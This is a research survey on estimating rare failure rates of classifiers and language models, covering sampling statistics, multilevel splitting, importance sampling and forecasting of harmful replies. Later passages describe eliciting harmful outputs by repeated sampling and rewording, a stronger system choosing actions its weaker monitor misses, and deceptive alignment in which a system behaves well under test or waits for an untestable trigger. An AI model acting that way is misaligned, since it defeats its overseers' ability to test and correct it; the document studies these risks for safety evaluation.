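When a classifier is used heavily or its failures are serious, the natural distribution is still the right one to average over. But an ordinary test can't measure a very small error rate, and an error rate gives a disaster the same weight as a trivial mistake. When attackers choose the inputs or circumstances have changed, the average covers the wrong inputs, so even a perfect measurement of it would mislead.

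### Attackers and changed circumstances

A failure rate of 1 in 10 million inputs is reassuring if inputs arrive by chance, but much less so if someone is looking for the one that fails. Before relying on a count of failing inputs, an evaluator therefore has to ask whether anyone is selecting for failure. If nobody is, a system that fails on half its possible inputs will fail half the time, and the count gives the right answer. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose measuring how common failures are, but they accept that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more when there is an effective adversary.

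An attacker may not need much skill. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small language models, without using any technique to get around their safeguards. For each request, they first generated one reply by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 replies at random. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

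| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Someone who keeps asking can therefore often get a reply that would never appear in a normal test. A developer can respond by limiting the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% in ten attempts and 63% in 10,000. An attacker also needs a motive, and Gilmer and colleagues found few signs of one for the subtle image changes that most defences address. But these arguments are about particular attackers, and the average failure rate doesn't help to settle them.

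Inputs can also change without anyone intending harm. Suppose 99% of a test's photographs show daytime scenes and 1% show night scenes. One classifier errs on 1% of each kind. Another errs on 0.5% of the daytime scenes and 50.5% of the night scenes. Both have an overall error rate of 1%. If night scenes rise to 60% of the photographs in a northern winter, the first classifier's error rate stays at 1%, but the second's rises to 30.5%.

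If the evaluator can predict the change, they can build a new operational profile and average over that. If not, there is a case for requiring the classifier to work on every input, however unlikely. Cryptographers reason like this when they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. Implausibility is therefore a weaker objection than the possibility that nobody can build such a classifier, or that it would lose too much accuracy on ordinary inputs.

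### Heavy use and costly failures

At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, a billion uses produce about 100 failures. If failures are independent, the chance of having none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A billion uses is realistic, since language models answer billions of queries a day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of a harmful reply. It produces one harmful reply a day on average. The chance of at least one is about 63% on a given day and over 99.9% within a week.

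Rare failures also add up across different causes. If a system has 100 independent weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Weaknesses that seem far-fetched one at a time can therefore matter together.

Rare failures matter when their total harm is large or when even one is unacceptable. Many failures can still do negligible harm, as when a classifier mislabels a hundred film reviews in a billion.

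*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur. Destroying all life on Earth would count, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not, though it is clearly undesirable. The paper's example of unacceptable failure is an AI engineering assistant that may give good advice on average, which doesn't compensate for advice that leads to a catastrophe.

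An average can account for rare, serious failures if the evaluator weights each failure by the harm it does, but the result is only as good as the estimated failure rate. If a failure does a billion units of harm and the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3 in 10,000, the expected harm per use could be anywhere from 0 to 300,000 units. Checking outputs before anyone acts on them can also limit the damage. In ARC's example, however, checking every output is too expensive, and blocking an action could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.

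Two other reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes have less to do with how to score a classifier. People tend to be too optimistic about their plans, which is a reason to raise an estimated failure rate but not to assume that failure is certain. A researcher may also choose to work on a grim scenario because that work would make the most difference, which may be sensible but isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

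### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a classifier gets through 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, a test this long would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence but can't distinguish between lower ones.

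| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A classifier that passes all 10,000 tests could therefore be perfect, or it could fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. The bound assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the uses and that the evaluator notices every failure. If the evaluator notices only half the failures, the bound doubles.

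Measuring a rate takes even more samples than bounding it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if the rate is far below one failure per *n* samples, the estimate from *n* samples is almost always 0, so it doesn't help distinguish a rate of 1 in 10¹⁰ from one of 1 in 10²⁰. They used about 4.3 billion samples to get reference values for their experiments, but an event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that many samples. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, calculate that the standard error is then about 48% of the value.

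### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate a small probability by breaking it into a series of larger ones. Their method, multilevel splitting, requires a score that shows how close each input comes to causing a failure. For an image classifier, this can be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. The prediction changes when the difference reaches 0. With typical settings, the procedure is:

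1. Draw 10,000 inputs from a stated distribution, such as copies of one image with random noise, and compute the score of each.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of the scores reach. If that threshold would be above 0, use 0 instead.
3. Record the share of inputs that reach the threshold and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
5. Move each copy in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies representative of all the inputs above the threshold.
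6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the threshold reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

If the first six rounds each give a share of 10% and the last gives 30%, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million, even though no single round requires estimating a share below 10%.

Moving the copies takes 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million runs of the network per round, or about 60 million in this example. Plain sampling would take about 330 million runs to find 100 failures. The advantage of splitting grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a failure 1,000 times as rare, splitting needs only three more rounds, or about 90 million runs in total, while plain sampling needs about 330 billion.

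Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 rules for its behaviour, and exact methods had shown that the network could break 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172 and no false ones. Plain sampling missed the 8 rarest, even with 10 billion samples per rule. A typical run of splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

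The method depends on a score that rises as inputs get closer to failure. If a network fails only when the input contains an exact password, a nearly correct password may score no higher than any other text, in which case the score can't guide the search. The program also stops and returns 0 if its running estimate falls below a preset minimum, so a result of 0 doesn't prove that there are no failures.

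### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are more common, and gives each one a weight to correct for this:

failure rate = the average over inputs *x* drawn from Q of F(*x*) × P(*x*)/Q(*x*)

P is the original distribution and Q is the new one. Suppose an unusual kind of input has a probability of 1 in a million under P, and Q raises it to 1 in 10 without changing the relative probabilities of inputs within that kind. Each of these inputs then gets a weight of 1/100,000. If 1,000 draws from Q include 100 such inputs and the classifier fails on 40 of them, the estimated probability of such a failure under P is (40 × 1/100,000) / 1,000, or 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling would have needed millions of draws to find one of these failures.

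Wu and Hilton tested two versions of this on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens in eight styles, such as Python code or Spanish, with each token drawn independently. An input counted as a failure if the model's most probable next token was a particular target token. The true probability of failure ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the target, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

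One version of importance sampling adjusts the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together. Both beat the alternatives Wu and Hilton tried. The separate adjustments worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

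The comparison depends on how one scores the estimates. With true probability *p* and estimate *q*, Wu and Hilton used

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This suits an evaluator who worries more about missing a danger than about a false alarm. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

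### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Importance sampling still requires finding inputs that cause failures, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. No one can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability can still be estimated at roughly 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because all the codes are about equally likely.

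ARC hopes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a similar way, from the structure of the network. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰, and we can calculate this without finding an example. But if the features are always active together, the probability is 1%, so the estimate depends on knowing how the features are related.

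In their simplest serious attempt at this, Wu and Hilton record a network's activations (its internal numbers) on many inputs and split each set of activations into a part that points towards the target output and a remainder. They then combine every such part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, so 65,000 inputs give over 4 billion artificial combinations. This method did better than fitting a bell curve, but worse than importance sampling.

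ARC also describes modelling the distribution of activations one layer at a time, and explains how this can go wrong. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but a layer-by-layer model that can't represent the function treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates that they match half the time. ARC regards such methods as a starting point, and reported that they hadn't yet beaten importance sampling.

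Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have since shown that this kind of analysis can beat plain sampling in a simple case. An MLP is a fully connected network, and theirs had random weights and Gaussian inputs. They calculated the approximate means and correlations of the activations at each layer, along with higher-order statistics that describe departures from a bell curve. They then estimated the probability that the output exceeded a high threshold. With as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the typical error was below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. A sample of that size would contain no such event 99% of the time. However, the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, and training creates structure that makes independence a bad assumption.

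Parulekar and Liu estimate rare failures in trained language models. Text can't be changed in very small steps, which makes the multilevel splitting of Webb and colleagues hard to apply, so they move through the space of activations instead. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat Wu and Hilton's recombination of activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, Wu and Hilton's method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. The better choice therefore depends on whether missed dangers or false alarms are worse.

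Their method must assume a distribution for the activations, and it may use activations that no text can produce. They tested it only on the same small models and artificial inputs that Wu and Hilton used. They describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests, not as a safety guarantee.

A developer could also train the network to lower its estimated chance of failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the failures found. Training on estimates based on activations could in principle also reduce failures that nobody has found, but it might lower the estimate without lowering the true risk.

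All these methods need a reliable way to recognise a failure. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine a stronger system's proposals. If this checker catches only a small share of the catastrophic proposals, the estimated failure rate will be too low but may still give a warning. If the stronger system can choose actions that the checker never catches, the estimate could be close to 0 even though the system is dangerous.

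### Forecasting from a small test to heavy use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that a model's replies to the same query vary. A query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. This can be above zero even if the behaviour hasn't yet occurred. The highest elicitation probability among a million queries is usually higher than the highest among a thousand, and Jones and colleagues try to predict by how much:

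1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a test, and keep the ten highest.
2. For each of these, find the share of test queries with a probability at least as high, and write that share as 1/*n*.
3. Fit a straight line to −log(−log *p*) against log *n*, where *p* is the elicitation probability.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The double logarithm comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Along the line, −log *p* is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that factor is one half, and the highest elicitation probability is about 0.03% in 100 queries and 1.8% in 1,000. The forecast is then 13.5% in 10,000 queries and 37% in 100,000.

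Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with large sets of queries that another model had written to elicit harmful information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, that figure was 72%. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the ten highest, underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

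To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence rather than of any harmful reply. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand queries to a billion covers six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The fit also uses only ten queries, so one unusual query can change the forecast considerably.

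Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed for the first step by using importance sampling on the replies. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that is more likely to produce harmful ones, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. This matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also uses another model to classify replies as harmful, so that model's errors affect the estimate.

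### Why an estimate may not carry over to other inputs

The formula for importance sampling also shows what happens to a failure rate when the inputs change:

new failure rate = the average over the old inputs *x* of F(*x*) × P_new(*x*)/P_old(*x*)

To calculate this, an evaluator needs to know which inputs fail and how much more common each will become. The old failure rate doesn't contain that information, which is why the two photograph classifiers with the same error rate could perform so differently in winter.

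If no input becomes more than *k* times as common, the failure rate can rise at most *k*-fold. The same kind of limit links conditional value-at-risk to a worst case over distributions. With *k* = 1,000, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million can rise to at most 1 in 10,000. But if some new inputs could never occur under the old distribution, no finite *k* applies, and the old estimate doesn't limit the new failure rate.

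Webb and colleagues trained an image network to withstand changes to each pixel of up to 0.1 of its range. As training went on, random changes of up to 0.2 became less likely to cause errors, but after about 20 passes through the data, random changes of up to 0.3 became more likely to cause them. An evaluator who tested only the smaller changes would have concluded that the network was still improving.

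Changes of wording can matter far more. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording that raised it most. So an accurate estimate for one wording can be almost useless for another with the same meaning.

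Jones and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they had divided the requests at random, so both groups came from the same distribution, and versions of the same request could appear in both. The result therefore supports extrapolating only to more queries of the same kind. They say that they didn't study changes in the distribution of queries.

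One possible remedy is to estimate failures over a much broader distribution than the expected one. ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs, or having people or AI systems generate unusual but realistic ones. The broadest choice, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs, includes every input that can cause a failure, but may give the important ones almost no weight. For example, if one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings makes up 1 in 1,000 real uses, fixing a failure on it would matter a great deal to users but would hardly change the uniform estimate.

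The hardest case for any choice of distribution is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well whenever it suspects a test. ARC hopes that such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, making its estimated chance of catastrophe small but noticeably higher than a harmless system's. This works only if the evaluator's distribution includes inputs that could fool the system. A system might instead wait for something that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later. ARC acknowledges that its proposed distributions would miss this case, and that the evaluator would need to know as much about future inputs as the system does.
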